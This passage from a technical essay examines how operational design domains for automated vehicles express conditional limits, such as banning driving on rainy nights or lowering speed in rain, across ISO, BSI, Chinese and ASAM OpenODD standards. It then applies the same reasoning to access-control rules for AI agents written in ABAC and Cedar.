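Developers can also start from a regulation's requirements and work back to the conditions in which their sensors meet them. Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri do this for an automated lane keeping system in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*. UN Regulation 157, which covers such systems, sets a maximum speed of 130 km/h and a minimum forward detection range for each speed. At 130 km/h, that minimum is 150 m.

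Eichenseer and colleagues next used a driving simulator to measure how far the sensors reach in different conditions, and obtained these ranges.

| Sensors | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 204.8 m | 135.0 m |
| Camera and lidar | 204.8 m | 193.4 m |

The camera alone is not sufficient at night, so the ODD includes an added statement that the system "shall not operate at nighttime up to speed of 130 km/h". Adding a lidar instead would have raised the range at night to well above 150 m.

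Read literally, the new statement bans all night driving, since the system never exceeds 130 km/h. The measurements do not require a total ban, because the wet-road figures in the stopping-distance table show that 135 m is enough to stop from about 120 km/h. A shifting limit, with a lower top speed at night, would fit the evidence better and keep much of the night service, provided the camera also met the range the regulation requires at that speed.

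The example does not include rain, though Eichenseer and colleagues say that manufacturers should study it too. If they study it separately from darkness, they can miss a problem. Suppose rain reduces the range of the car with both sensors by a quarter, day or night, which is about what Cowan and Stowe's trend for lidar gives at 25 mm/h. The car then detects objects at 154 m on a rainy day and 193 m on a dry night, both above the required 150 m, but at only 145 m on a rainy night. A developer who checked darkness only in dry weather and rain only in daylight would approve both and miss the failure.

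### Limits in regulations, permits and products

Regulation 157 therefore contains both kinds of limit. The maximum of 130 km/h is independent, while the detection requirement is conditional because the minimum range depends on the speed. This requirement applies to the vehicle's equipment and includes no condition for rain or darkness. But because rain and darkness shorten the sensors' range, a manufacturer may have to lower the top speed in those conditions to comply.

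A permit can set many limits that don't depend on one another. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The cars could carry paying passengers only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph (48 km/h), and not in heavy rain or heavy fog. All these limits applied at once, but none depended on another. The speed limit was the same in light rain as on a clear night, and at every permitted hour. The limits would have been conditional if, for example, the permit had allowed daytime rides at a lower speed. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, and this one is no longer in effect.

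Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for motorways, is closer to a conditional rule. Its top speed in Germany was at first 60 km/h and later 95 km/h, and Mercedes-Benz tied the higher speed to the lane and the surrounding traffic. If a driver can still use the system at lower speeds when those conditions aren't met, the top speed depends on the lane and traffic. If the system is unavailable at any speed without them, the lane, traffic and speed limits are independent. The advertised top speed is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the full conditions of use.

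## What do vehicle ODD standards require when attributes interact?

The main ODD documents used to omit dependent limits but now require developers to write them down. They catalogue attributes in great detail but give very little guidance on which ones are likely to interact. A developer who hasn't noticed that rain and darkness interact could follow these documents and still list separate limits for each.

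### Checklists and narratives

Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018) treat the ODD as a checklist in *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. They drew attributes from more than 50 sources, including press releases and videos of prototypes, and sorted them into six groups: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, environmental conditions, connectivity and zones. They also give sample ODDs for traffic jam systems, motorway systems and robotaxis. Each sample lists weather and operational constraints in separate tables, with no obvious place for a rule that connects them, such as a lower speed in rain.

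Thorn and colleagues expect a vehicle's automated features to have separate ODDs, which can partly replace a conditional rule. Suppose a car has a traffic-jam feature that works in any weather at up to 60 km/h and a motorway feature that works only in dry weather at up to 130 km/h. Each ODD is a plain list, but the car's top automated speed depends on the weather. A manufacturer could express many conditional limits this way, though a long series of features would be harder to follow than one rule.

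The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2020), whose members included Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen, recommends that developers start from a map. They first choose the routes the vehicle will use, then describe the roads and local weather, then identify what the vehicle should avoid. Finally, they write a narrative of what the ODD permits and excludes.

Examining particular routes reveals some interactions. AVSC mentions low ground that floods when it rains, and suggests that a vehicle might avoid certain roads during rush hour, which is a conditional rule because the permitted roads depend on the time. Its most specific warning about a combination, given in a footnote, is that some vehicles may roll over if they brake and change lanes at the same time on downhill slopes of 4% or more with tight curves. Separate limits on slope, curvature, braking and lane changes would either fail to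 prevent this danger or ban a good deal of ordinary driving.

Some of AVSC's labels also include interactions that a reader can't see. "Moderate rain" in an ODD stands for how much the rain obstructs the sensors and how that obstruction combines with other variables to affect performance. If those variables include darkness, the developers have already accounted for its interaction with rain when choosing the rain limit. Similarly, AVSC grades road markings as "good" if they are clearly visible in the normal conditions of that particular ODD, so the same markings could get a better grade in an ODD limited to dry days than in one that includes rainy nights.

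AVSC's two sample definitions for a service in central Detroit, one a table and the other prose, show how easily a conditional rule can appear by accident. The table permits light rain and light snow "provided road surface conditions are not exceeded". This proviso adds nothing, because a separate row excludes standing water and snow-covered roads in all weather. The prose version permits light rain and light snow "provided the road surface is not covered by snow", and has no separate limit on the surface. The vehicle may therefore use a snow-covered road on the sunny morning after a storm if the proviso applies only while rain or snow is falling, but not if it applies in all weather.

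### From "may" to "shall"

Khastgir addresses dependence between attributes directly in the 2020 edition of PAS 1883, but only in an explanatory note. Khastgir writes that attributes "may have interdependence and their relationship may be defined in a prescribed format", and gives the example of a vehicle with a top speed of 70 mph (113 km/h) without rain and 40 mph (64 km/h) in rain. Notes in PAS 1883 are not binding, and the word "may" would make this one optional anyway. The document's scope also excludes the format of the definition, so a developer who wanted to follow the note would have had to find a format elsewhere.

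ISO strengthened the wording. Under its July 2022 draft, the relationship between attributes "shall be defined in a prescribed format", and "shall" marks a requirement in a standard. The published version, ISO 34503 (August 2023), keeps those words. Clause 12 covers the format, with subclauses on conditional statements and on relationships between attributes. ISO also refers to ASAM's OpenODD, which was then still in development.

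The published text slightly softens the draft's wording on decisions made on the road, such as the ADS or a dispatcher reducing the top speed in rain, by changing "shall decide" to "need to decide". But it adds a firm requirement that the ADS or the dispatcher be able to compare the written ODD with current conditions.

A larger weakness is that the requirement helps only with relationships a developer has recognised. ISO states that attributes may depend on one another, but the clause does not require anyone to look for these dependencies. If the shuttle's developers never tested it on a rainy night, they could believe in good faith that a definition with separate lines for rain and light complies with the standard.

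ISO also relaxed Khastgir's requirement that every road type in an ODD have an associated speed limit, making it only a recommendation. The wording seems to refer to the road's speed limit rather than the vehicle's top speed, but it at least makes developers consider speed and road type together.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to ISO's standard. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) explains the grammar of ODD definitions in more detail, adds examples and removes material that ISO has superseded. According to BSI, the guide also covers how to describe wind and rain that vary over space and time, and extends the attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users. This should help developers write more precise conditional rules, since a rule that depends on rain needs a clear measure of rain. Among the changes, BSI does not mention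 a method for finding interactions between attributes.

### A sample ODD with one exception

Khastgir writes in an annex of examples that a checklist is easy to complete but might fail to capture dependencies, such as a rule that a vehicle may use motorways only if there is no rain.

The annex then gives a sample ODD twice, as a checklist and as text. The checklist has "Yes" beside motorways. The text also allows them, but ends with the exception "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]." This is the only conditional rule in the annex. The definition from the Capri trial also appears in both forms, and neither form contains a conditional rule.

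Khastgir presents the text as corresponding to the checklist, but the two describe different domains, since only the text excludes wet motorways. Neither version has an entry for weather, so the effect of this exception depends on an unstated default. If the default is restrictive, forbidding anything unlisted, the vehicle may never drive in rain and the exception is pointless. The exception makes sense only if the default is permissive, but then the vehicle may drive through a cloudburst on any other allowed road, which a cautious developer would probably not want.

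A table can express the rule if it has separate columns for dry and wet weather. On the permissive reading, the sample ODD would look like this.

| Road type | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways | Yes | No |
| Radial roads (A-roads) | Yes | Yes |
| Distributor roads (B-roads) | Yes | Yes |
| Minor roads | No | No |

The problem with the original checklist is therefore that it gives only one answer for each attribute. A table with a second column works well for one dependence, but becomes awkward when the permitted roads also depend on light, traffic and wind.

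### Lower speeds in rain

ISO uses the same speed example as Khastgir but replaces miles with kilometres, so the limits become 70 km/h without rain and 40 km/h in rain. Both are more than a third lower than in PAS 1883. The figures are presumably illustrative rather than taken from vehicle tests.

They are still plausible. With the delay and decelerations assumed in the earlier stopping-distance table, a vehicle needs about 33 m to stop from 70 km/h on a dry road. On a wet road, it could stop within the same distance from about 57 km/h. From 40 km/h on a wet road, it would need 18 m, so the 40 km/h limit would suit a vehicle whose sensors see a little over half as far in rain as in dry weather.

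A rule like this changes what the vehicle has to monitor. If an ODD permits every kind of rain at every permitted speed, the vehicle can stay inside the ODD without detecting rain. Under ISO's example, it has to detect whether it is raining whenever it drives faster than 40 km/h. If its rain sensor failed, it would have to drive at 40 km/h or less, even on a dry day.

A vehicle also needs time to slow down when conditions change from dry to wet. If it is travelling at 70 km/h when the first drops fall, it is immediately outside its ODD, and braking at a moderate 2 m/s² takes about four seconds to bring it down to 40 km/h. ISO expects the system to forecast an approaching boundary early enough to respond. The example rule has no grace period, but a developer could add a short one or rely on weather data for the forecast.

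The rule also doesn't specify how much rain counts, so the vehicle must slow to 40 km/h in the lightest drizzle and be able to handle a cloudburst at that speed. A more useful definition would set different top speeds for different bands of rain and exclude the heaviest rain. That rule would be longer, and the vehicle would have to measure how hard it is raining as well as detect rain.

### Two minutes of heavy rain

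ISO also lets manufacturers include time in a limit. For example, an ODD could permit heavy rain for up to two minutes. At 40 km/h, a vehicle covers about 1.3 km in that time, which may be enough to get through a short shower or reach a safe place to stop.

Under this limit, the vehicle needs a record of recent rainfall, as well as the current rate, to determine whether it is inside its ODD. Rain of 10 mm/h is acceptable after one minute but unacceptable after three.

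Whether the two-minute limit is conditional depends on which attributes the taxonomy has. If it has separate attributes for rain intensity and time since the rain began, the limit is conditional because it applies only when the rain is heavy. ISO suggests adding a subattribute instead. If this measures minutes of continuous heavy rain, its value stays at zero in lighter rain, so a maximum of two minutes can go in a plain list. The subattribute removes the dependence on rain intensity, just as the angles in the aircraft landing example removed the dependence on distance.

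The developer still has to define that attribute carefully, including whether the count restarts if the rain eases for ten seconds. The count also depends on how the vehicle measures rain. Khastgir requires developers to state the period over which they measure rainfall, and a long period can hide a short burst. Two minutes of rain at 20 mm/h followed by eight dry minutes average 4 mm/h, which Khastgir's bands class as moderate. A vehicle that relied on ten-minute averages would not detect that it had reached its two-minute limit.

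### "Allowed" and "not allowed" in the Chinese standard

China's national standard GB/T 45312, *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), came into force on 28 February 2025 and is recommended rather than mandatory. It covers "operational design conditions", which include the ODD and the state of the vehicle and its occupants.

Each condition, or "element", must have a name and a requirement that describes it as "allowed" or "not allowed". For elements such as lane width, the developer gives a range. An element may also have associations with other elements, which must be clear "if involved". This phrase, from the English translation, could mean that developers must state every association that exists, or only that any they choose to state must be clear. The second reading seems more likely because the standard introduces associations with the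 word "may".

An allowed element does not affect whether the system can start, and the system must be able to keep driving when the element is present. An element that is not allowed prevents the system from starting or causes it to exit. Rain fits neither definition for the shuttle, because it makes no difference by day but rules out driving at night. A plain list of elements therefore cannot describe the shuttle's domain. The description needs an association between rain and night, even though associations are optional.

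Lane width has a similar problem. The standard describes it as the width suitable for different types of vehicle and speed ranges, which implies that the limit can vary with both. But the standard only requires the developer to state the range of widths that the system allows. If a truck needs a wider lane at 80 km/h than at 40 km/h, the developer has to record that in an optional association.

People could easily overlook these associations when comparing systems. OpenODC's *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions*, an open-source project, has put the standard's 144 elements into a machine-readable form and transcribed its worked example, a Level 3 system for expressways. Its format has one field for whether the system permits an element and another for associations, and users can compare up to four systems side by side. If two shuttles both permitted rain and night,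 but one had an association that excluded rainy nights, anyone who checked only the permission fields would think the shuttles equivalent.

### Which interactions should developers look for?

The catalogues of attributes take up about seven pages in the 2020 edition of PAS 1883, 15 in ISO's standard and 31 in the English translation of the Chinese one. ISO's subclauses on conditional statements and on relationships between attributes fit on a single page. Page counts are a crude measure, since a grammar for conditional rules can be short, but none of those pages would help a developer much in deciding which rules to write.

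The documents only hint at interactions between attributes. Khastgir advises developers to consider combined weather conditions, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze. Another note suggests listing the manoeuvres a vehicle can perform, such as changing lanes, because bad weather or a fault may leave it with fewer. Khastgir's examples connect rain with speed, motorways and wind but not with darkness, so they would not remind the shuttle's developers to check rainy nights.

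Khastgir and ISO both state that all attributes are equally important. This may discourage developers from neglecting part of the taxonomy, but it does not help them decide which combinations to examine first. The 144 elements in the Chinese standard alone form 10,296 pairs. Khastgir and ISO also require test procedures for the attributes in a definition, but a developer could apparently meet that requirement by testing rain and darkness separately.

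Leaving the choice to manufacturers is defensible because no standard could list every interaction for every design. AVSC argues that an ODD is part of a product's design, and that outsiders can neither specify it in full nor discover all of it by testing. Interactions also vary between vehicles. In Perez and colleagues' track tests, darkness made the camera less accurate but did not affect the radar, so one vehicle may need a limit at night that another does not.

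But a standard could list the likely interactions, because speed, rain and darkness affect sensing and stopping in nearly all road vehicles. ISO could list about a dozen combinations, including rain at night and high speed on a wet road, and require developers either to test each one or to explain why it does not matter for their vehicle. Manufacturers would still set the limits. The extra work would be modest compared with completing the existing catalogues, and it would catch the shuttle's problem.

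Such a list would be especially useful when an ODD names a zone, because ISO then treats everything inside the zone as part of the ODD unless the developer explicitly excludes it. ISO also notes that a geofenced zone may already imply other attributes, including environmental ones. A developer who draws a boundary around a town centre without excluding rainy nights may therefore have included them in the ODD.

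## How is a conditional limit written, and what does it mean?

ISO requires developers to write down how attributes depend on one another and refers them to OpenODD, ASAM's language for ODDs. The OpenODD concept paper (ASAM, 2022) lists conditional statements among its requirements and gives short examples in two proposed notations. At least one example, read literally, means something quite different from what ASAM intended.

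### One rule in two notations

Suppose a vehicle may not use motorways in rain. The first notation borrows from OpenSCENARIO 2.0, ASAM's language for describing traffic scenarios. In it, ASAM writes the rule like this:

`keep(weather.rain != none => road != motorway)`

The word `keep` means that the statement in brackets must be true of every combination in the domain. `weather.rain` is the rain attribute in the weather group, and its values are none, light, moderate and heavy. `!=` means "is not equal to" and `=>` means "implies". So the line means that if there is any rain, the road is not a motorway.

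The second notation is closer to English:

`SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain`

`SUITABLE` puts motorways inside the domain, and `EXCEPT WHEN` introduces the condition that takes them out of it. A line can also start with `UNSUITABLE`, or use `WHEN` without `EXCEPT`. ASAM compares a definition in this notation to a database query that returns every situation inside the domain and no others.

Irvine, Schwalb and colleagues had already proposed something similar in *A Two-Level Abstraction ODD Definition Language* (2021). Their language has a structured English form for regulators and engineers, with statements that include conditions, exclude them or make them depend on one another. It also has a version for computers with formal semantics, which are exact rules for what each statement accepts. According to *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025), those semantics are based on the database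 language SQL.

ASAM's other main example is a vehicle that may drive at up to 80 km/h, but only up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. The first notation needs two lines. The first sets the general limit:

`keep(max_speed < 80 kph)`

The second lowers it in fog:

`keep(weather == heavy_fog => (max_speed <= 40 kph))`

Here `==` means "is equal to", `<` means "less than" and `<=` means "at most". The first line excludes a top speed of exactly 80 km/h, but ASAM's version in the second notation includes it.

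The first notation can also express a limit that varies continuously. Another ASAM example requires the vehicle's speed to stay below 0.95 times the speed limit, which a function looks up. The vehicle must therefore stay below 47.5 km/h on a 50 km/h road and below 95 km/h on a 100 km/h road. A developer could use the same arithmetic to write Nenchev's cruise control rule exactly, which was not possible in Shakeri's grammar.

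### When the condition is false

An implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. On a dry day, the first half of the motorway rule is false, so the rule is satisfied on every kind of road and restricts nothing.

The fog rule limits speed in heavy fog, but it does not permit driving in those conditions. A developer could add a line that excludes heavy fog without contradicting the fog rule, which would then have nothing left to restrict. The rule also does not reserve low speeds for fog, so a vehicle may drive at 30 km/h on a clear day.

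ASAM writes the motorway rule in the opposite direction elsewhere in the paper, so that being on a motorway implies no rain. The two versions are logically equivalent because both exclude only rainy motorways. Neither specifies what the vehicle should do if rain starts while it is on a motorway. The vehicle can't control the weather, so it has to leave the motorway or come to a safe stop.

The wording of a condition determines whether it covers values added later. In one example, ASAM limits speed to 60 km/h if the rain is heavy, and bans motorways if the rain is anything other than none or light. If somebody later added "cloudburst" to the possible values for rain, the motorway ban would cover it automatically, because a cloudburst is neither none nor light. The speed limit would not apply in a cloudburst, even though the rain is worse, because it names only heavy rain.

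### "Must, if" and "allowed when"

The motorway and fog rules in the first notation are restrictions. If R₁, R₂, … are the sets of combinations that satisfy each restriction, the domain is their intersection, R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ …, so adding a restriction can only shrink the domain or leave it unchanged. With permissions, the domain is instead the union, P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ …, of the sets of combinations that each permission accepts, so adding a permission can only enlarge the domain or leave it unchanged.

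Leaving a restriction out of the definition is usually less safe than leaving out a permission, because the domain becomes too large and the vehicle may drive in conditions it can't handle. A missing permission makes the domain too small, which reduces service.

ASAM's speed limit for heavy rain mixes the two. The first notation has a restriction: if the rain is heavy, the speed must be between 0 and 60 km/h. The second has what looks like a permission:

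`SUITABLE rain.heavy WHEN speed < 60`

The table compares the two, assuming each is the only line in its definition. A restrictive default rejects everything that no line permits, and a permissive default accepts everything that no line forbids.

| Situation | "Must, if" restriction | "Allowed when", restrictive default | "Allowed when", permissive default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, 50 km/h | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
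| Heavy rain, 70 km/h | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| No rain, 50 km/h | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| No rain, 70 km/h | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |

The permission and the restriction describe different domains under either default. With a restrictive default, the developer needs another line to permit driving in lighter rain and dry weather. With a permissive default, the permission has no effect, because the definition already accepts what it permits. A reader might instead take "when" to mean "only when". The line would then forbid heavy rain at 70 km/h under either default. ASAM's comparison with a database query does not settle this, because it explains what a finished definition means but not how its lines combine.

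ASAM recommends considering a restrictive default, but it also wants developers to be able to mix permissions and restrictions. A mixture needs a rule for which one wins. In another example, one line permits speeds above 10 km/h, with an exception for heavy rain:

`SUITABLE speed > 10 EXCEPT WHEN rain.heavy`

The next line permits heavy rain at speeds between 10 and 60 km/h. If `EXCEPT` only withholds the first permission, the second line can grant it, and a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h in heavy rain is inside its domain. If `EXCEPT` is a ban, the two lines conflict. ASAM makes the user responsible for ensuring that such mixtures do not change the definition's scope.

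For vehicles, it seems best for bans to override permissions. That way, a developer who adds a careless permission cannot cancel a ban that someone else wrote for safety. The drawback is that a developer who wants an exception to a ban has to edit the ban itself.

### The heavy-fog example

ASAM's fog rule goes wrong in the second notation. The example first defines `speed_high` as more than 40 and up to 80 km/h, and `speed_low` as up to 40 km/h. The next rule matches the stated aim:

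`UNSUITABLE speed_high WHEN heavy_fog`

The last line does not:

`SUITABLE speed_safe AND speed_low EXCEPT WHEN heavy_fog`

In the motorway example, `EXCEPT WHEN Rain` makes motorways unsuitable in rain. Read the same way, this line makes low speeds unsuitable in heavy fog, the one condition where the vehicle is supposed to use them. The line also uses `speed_safe`, which its example never defines. It may be a mistake for `safe_speed`, which ASAM defines in a different example.

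The table ignores `speed_safe` and uses a restrictive default.

| Speed | Fog | Intended | As written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | No heavy fog | Accepted | Accepted |
| 60 km/h | No heavy fog | Accepted | Rejected |
| 30 km/h | Heavy fog | Accepted | Rejected |
| 60 km/h | Heavy fog | Rejected | Rejected |
| 100 km/h | Either | Rejected | Rejected |

As written, the vehicle may never drive in heavy fog or exceed 40 km/h in any weather, because no line declares `speed_high` suitable. A permissive default would allow 60 km/h in clear weather but create a worse problem in heavy fog, where the definition would reject 60 km/h and accept 100 km/h because no line covers speeds above 80 km/h.

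The obvious repair is to delete the word `EXCEPT`. With a restrictive default, this would permit low speeds in heavy fog and nothing else, giving a vehicle that could drive only in heavy fog. A correct version attaches the exception to the higher speeds:

`SUITABLE speed_low`

`SUITABLE speed_high EXCEPT WHEN heavy_fog`

With a restrictive default, these two lines give the intended answer in every row of the table. The separate `UNSUITABLE` line is no longer necessary, but keeping it would do no harm.

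The rule was an illustration in a concept paper, and no vehicle depended on it. But specialists got it wrong even though it has only two attributes and they had just stated its aim in plain English. The error is hard to spot because the faulty line contains all the right words, and readers who already know the aim tend to see it there. Working through a few concrete situations by hand is enough to reveal the error.

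### Merging two definitions

A conditional rule can also arise when nobody has written one. In an example from ASAM, one ODD covers highways in sunny weather at up to 130 km/h, and another covers urban roads in sunny or rainy weather at up to 50 km/h. Each is a plain list, and a developer wants a single ODD that covers everything in either.

Merging them one attribute at a time allows far too many combinations. The merged definition permits any combination of a highway or urban road, sunny or rainy weather, and a speed up to 130 km/h.

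| Road | Weather | Top speed in the original ODDs | Top speed after merging by attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Sunny | 130 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Highway | Rainy | Not permitted | 130 km/h |
| Urban | Sunny | 50 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Urban | Rainy | 50 km/h | 130 km/h |

ASAM avoids this by attaching each value to the type of road it came from. Its merged ODD has the entry "Rainy @ Urban Roads" and a separate speed range for each type. These entries express two conditional rules: rain implies an urban road, and an urban road implies a speed of at most 50 km/h.

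Merging two plain lists gives another plain list only if one contains the other or they differ in just one attribute. Otherwise, each list has a value that the other lacks, and the two values belong to different attributes. Here, only the first ODD includes highways and only the second includes rain, so merging them attribute by attribute allows rainy highways, which neither ODD included.

The overlap of two lists is always a list, and developers can safely work it out one attribute at a time. If a vehicle's ODD permits speeds up to 50 km/h in sun or rain, and a town permits speeds up to 40 km/h in any weather, the vehicle may drive in the town at up to 40 km/h in sun or rain. Developers therefore need conditional rules more often when they extend a service than when they restrict it to a particular place.

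The word "union" can be confusing here. In a different example, ASAM combines three small weather ODDs into a single ODD that is meant to apply all their limits. One excludes storms, another excludes moderate and heavy rain, and the third excludes snow. A comment in the code describes one way of combining them as a union. This is a union of the rules, but the resulting ODD permits only conditions that all three original ODDs permit, which is the intersection of their domains.

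With three levels of wind, four of rain and a yes-or-no attribute for snow, there are 24 combinations. Four of them satisfy all three rules, but a true union of the domains would accept the 22 that satisfy at least one. It would permit a storm with heavy rain as long as it was not snowing.

The meaning of "@" depends on where it appears. In the merged ODD, "Rainy @ Urban Roads" means that the vehicle may drive in rain on urban roads. ASAM also compares a vehicle's ODD with a city's, and there "Snow @ City" means that snow appears in the city's definition but not in the vehicle's. A program that treated both entries as conditional permissions would let the vehicle drive in snow in the city, although the comparison lists snow as a condition the vehicle can't handle.

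### Conditions in OpenODD 1.0.0

ASAM (2025) released the finished standard, OpenODD 1.0.0, on 3 April. Developers can write its common data model in several formats, including spreadsheets, the OpenSCENARIO language and YAML, a text format that shows structure by indentation. They express conditions through modular rules that include or exclude particular circumstances.

For example, an editor from the company Cognisarc follows the OpenODD standard and generates YAML, according to *Welcome to the OpenODD DSL Documentation*. The user builds a definition from named modules. Each module has sections that include or exclude conditions, and the user chooses whether AND or OR joins the conditions in a section, according to Cognisarc's *Define an ODD Module*. Modules can contain other modules.

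Rafie and colleagues use a similar YAML format in their tool VeriODD, though they have not yet fully aligned it with the standard. In their parking assistant example, one module describes supported conditions, in which the parking space is more than 12 m long and on a curve. Another describes unsupported conditions, in which the surface has a puddle or snow and the location is on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The top-level module includes the first module and excludes the second.

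This exclusion bans a combination of conditions. The assistant can park on snow or on the shoulder, but not on a snowy shoulder. VeriODD translates the top-level module as "supported and not unsupported", so an exclusion always overrides an inclusion. The concept paper had left the user to decide which rule takes precedence.

In the same style, the shuttle's rule would look like this, with a module called `fixed_route` for its other limits.

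```yaml
rainy_night:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    rain: true
    night: true

shuttle_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - fixed_route
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - rainy_night
```

In the first module, `INCLUDE_AND` only defines what counts as a rainy night, so that the second module can exclude it. The name is a little misleading here, since `INCLUDE_AND` does not put rainy nights into the shuttle's domain.

The developer has to keep rain and night together in their own module. If `EXCLUDE_OR` listed them as two separate items, it would exclude any situation with rain or darkness, and the shuttle could run only in dry daylight. With the invented figures for the town, the correct rule accepts 90% of service hours and the mistaken one accepts 45%. This mistake is at least safe, but the opposite one, using AND where the developer needs OR, makes an exclusion too narrow. A vehicle that can't handle snow or ice would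 then stop only when it met both.

A developer can turn any implication into an exclusion, as with the shuttle's rule about unlit streets. The fog rule then excludes the combination of heavy fog and speeds above 40 km/h. This form is probably easier for most people to check, because it describes the forbidden situation directly and they don't have to remember what an implication means when its condition is false.

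### Dependencies between attributes that are not limits

Some ODD proposals contain dependencies that look like conditional limits but work differently. For example, Skoglund and colleagues state a rule in prose that links trucks to wider lanes, but they leave it out of their printed code.

Pkl, the language used in the paper, supports conditional statements, so a developer could add the missing rule. But Pkl checks a definition when somebody generates a file from it, not while a vehicle is driving. In one test, the template allowed speed limits up to 30, and Pkl refused to produce an ODD with a limit of 31. When a definition passes, Pkl can export it as a file of fixed values, such as a lane width of 2.8 m and a speed limit of 15. The exported file shown in the paper contains the checked values but not the rules used to check them. A vehicle that received only this file could not apply a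 limit that changed with the traffic.

Farm machines raise a different issue because they change their own surroundings. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) adds what it calls "condition-dependent variables" to the ODD. Each has a starting attribute, one or more triggers and an end attribute. For example, when a crop meets a harvester's cutter bar, its height may change from 70 cm to 20 cm. A stubble field becomes a cultivated field when a cultivator passes over it.

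These variables describe what will happen to the field and, despite their name, do not limit anything. A conditional limit describes where the machine may work. Felske and colleagues' example of an autonomous cultivator has independent limits, including a maximum slope of 10% and no rain, snow or hail. A conditional limit might instead allow slopes of up to 10% on dry soil but only 5% on wet soil.

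The two kinds of rule can still affect each other. Suppose a harvester had to drive more slowly in tall crops because they could hide a person. Its own cutting would change which speed limit applied, and the limit could differ between the uncut crop ahead and the stubble behind. The developers would have to specify which height the rule refers to.

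## How do agent rules tie a tool to certain data or counterparties?

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its customer records and its email. The agent may read the records and email people outside the company. It may email a customer record to an employee, but never to an outsider. This is the same problem as the shuttle's, with customer records and outsiders in place of rain and night.

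Software can apply this rule by checking each tool call on its own, as long as it can identify the type of file the agent is sending and the recipient. Rules that depend on the agent's earlier actions also require a record of those actions.

### Customer records and outside addresses

In plain logic, with `=>` again meaning "implies", the rule is:

`tool = email AND data = customer record => recipient = inside`

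The rule does not restrict calls that only read a record, or emails with other files attached, such as a price list.

Now suppose the company writes separate lists instead.

| Attribute | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Tool | Read, email |
| Data | Customer records, other files |
| Recipient | Inside the company, outside the company |

Each of these values occurs in a call the company wants to allow, so the company can't remove any of them from the lists. The lists therefore also allow an email that sends a customer record to an outsider, so the company's rule fails the replacement test.

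Giving each tool its own lists would solve some problems of this kind. If the agent may read personnel files but not email them, the company can leave personnel files off the email tool's list. But the email tool has to accept customer records, because colleagues may receive them, and outside addresses, because outsiders may receive other files. Separate lists can't stop the agent from emailing customer records to outsiders, because that restriction depends on two arguments of the same tool, the file and the address.

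A rule may work better if it forbids sending customer records to outsiders by any means, without naming a tool. It will still apply if the company later adds a file-sharing tool, which a rule about email will not cover.

One email can also have several attachments and recipients, and the rule has to hold for every pairing of a file with a recipient. Three files and two recipients make six pairs. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe a user who asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a colleague. Two of the three files are harmless, but only managers and the human resources department may see the third.

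### A payment limit that depends on the supplier

Suppose the same agent may pay up to €5,000 to an approved supplier but only €200 to any other. This is a shifting limit, but a plain list has to use one maximum for all suppliers. With a €200 maximum, the agent could not pay most invoices from approved suppliers. Raising it to €5,000 would let the agent send that much to a firm nobody has checked.

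Both of the company's rules have close counterparts among the vehicle examples.

| Type of rule | AI agent | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Combination ban | May email customer records and may email outsiders, but may not email customer records to outsiders | May drive in rain and may drive at night, but may not drive in rain at night |
| Shifting limit | Pays up to €5,000 to approved suppliers and €200 to others | Drives at up to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain |

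The payment limit is easier to apply than the speed limit, because a vehicle needs time to slow down. If a supplier loses its approval, software that checks the supplier's status before each payment can apply the lower limit to the next one.

### Attribute-based access control

Security engineers were writing rules like these long before AI agents existed. In attribute-based access control (ABAC), software allows or denies each request based on the properties of the user, the resource, the action and the setting. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined ABAC for US federal agencies in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where they call these four things the subject, object, operation and environment conditions.

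ABAC rules refer to properties, so a rule about customer records also covers records created later. The rules can be conditional but don't have to be, so a company could use ABAC to write three separate lists and have the same problem as before.

The recipient of an email has no obvious place among the four. When an employee opens a file, the same person requests and receives it, so describing the subject is enough. When an agent emails a file, the recipient is someone else, so the policy writer has to treat the recipient as a detail of the operation or of the environment.

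Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, follows a similar scheme. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a principal (whoever is acting) on a resource, and it can add conditions with `when` and `unless`. These conditions can also use the context, which holds other facts about the request. Cedar denies a request unless at least one permission applies, according to *RAISE* (2026), and a `forbid` rule overrides every permission. That precedence also seemed best for vehicles.

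The company's two rules could look like this in Cedar.

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"email", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"email", resource)
when   { resource.data_class == "customer_record" }
unless { context.recipient_inside };

permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount <= 200 ||
       (resource.approved && context.amount <= 5000) };
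```

Here `||` means "or" and `&&` means "and". The resource is the file in the email rules and the supplier in the payment rule.

The rules are short because the surrounding software has to determine whether a file is a customer record and whether an address is inside the company. Each Cedar request has only one resource, so the software has to make three requests for an email with three attachments. It should set `recipient_inside` to true only if every recipient is inside the company.

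### Conditions on tool arguments

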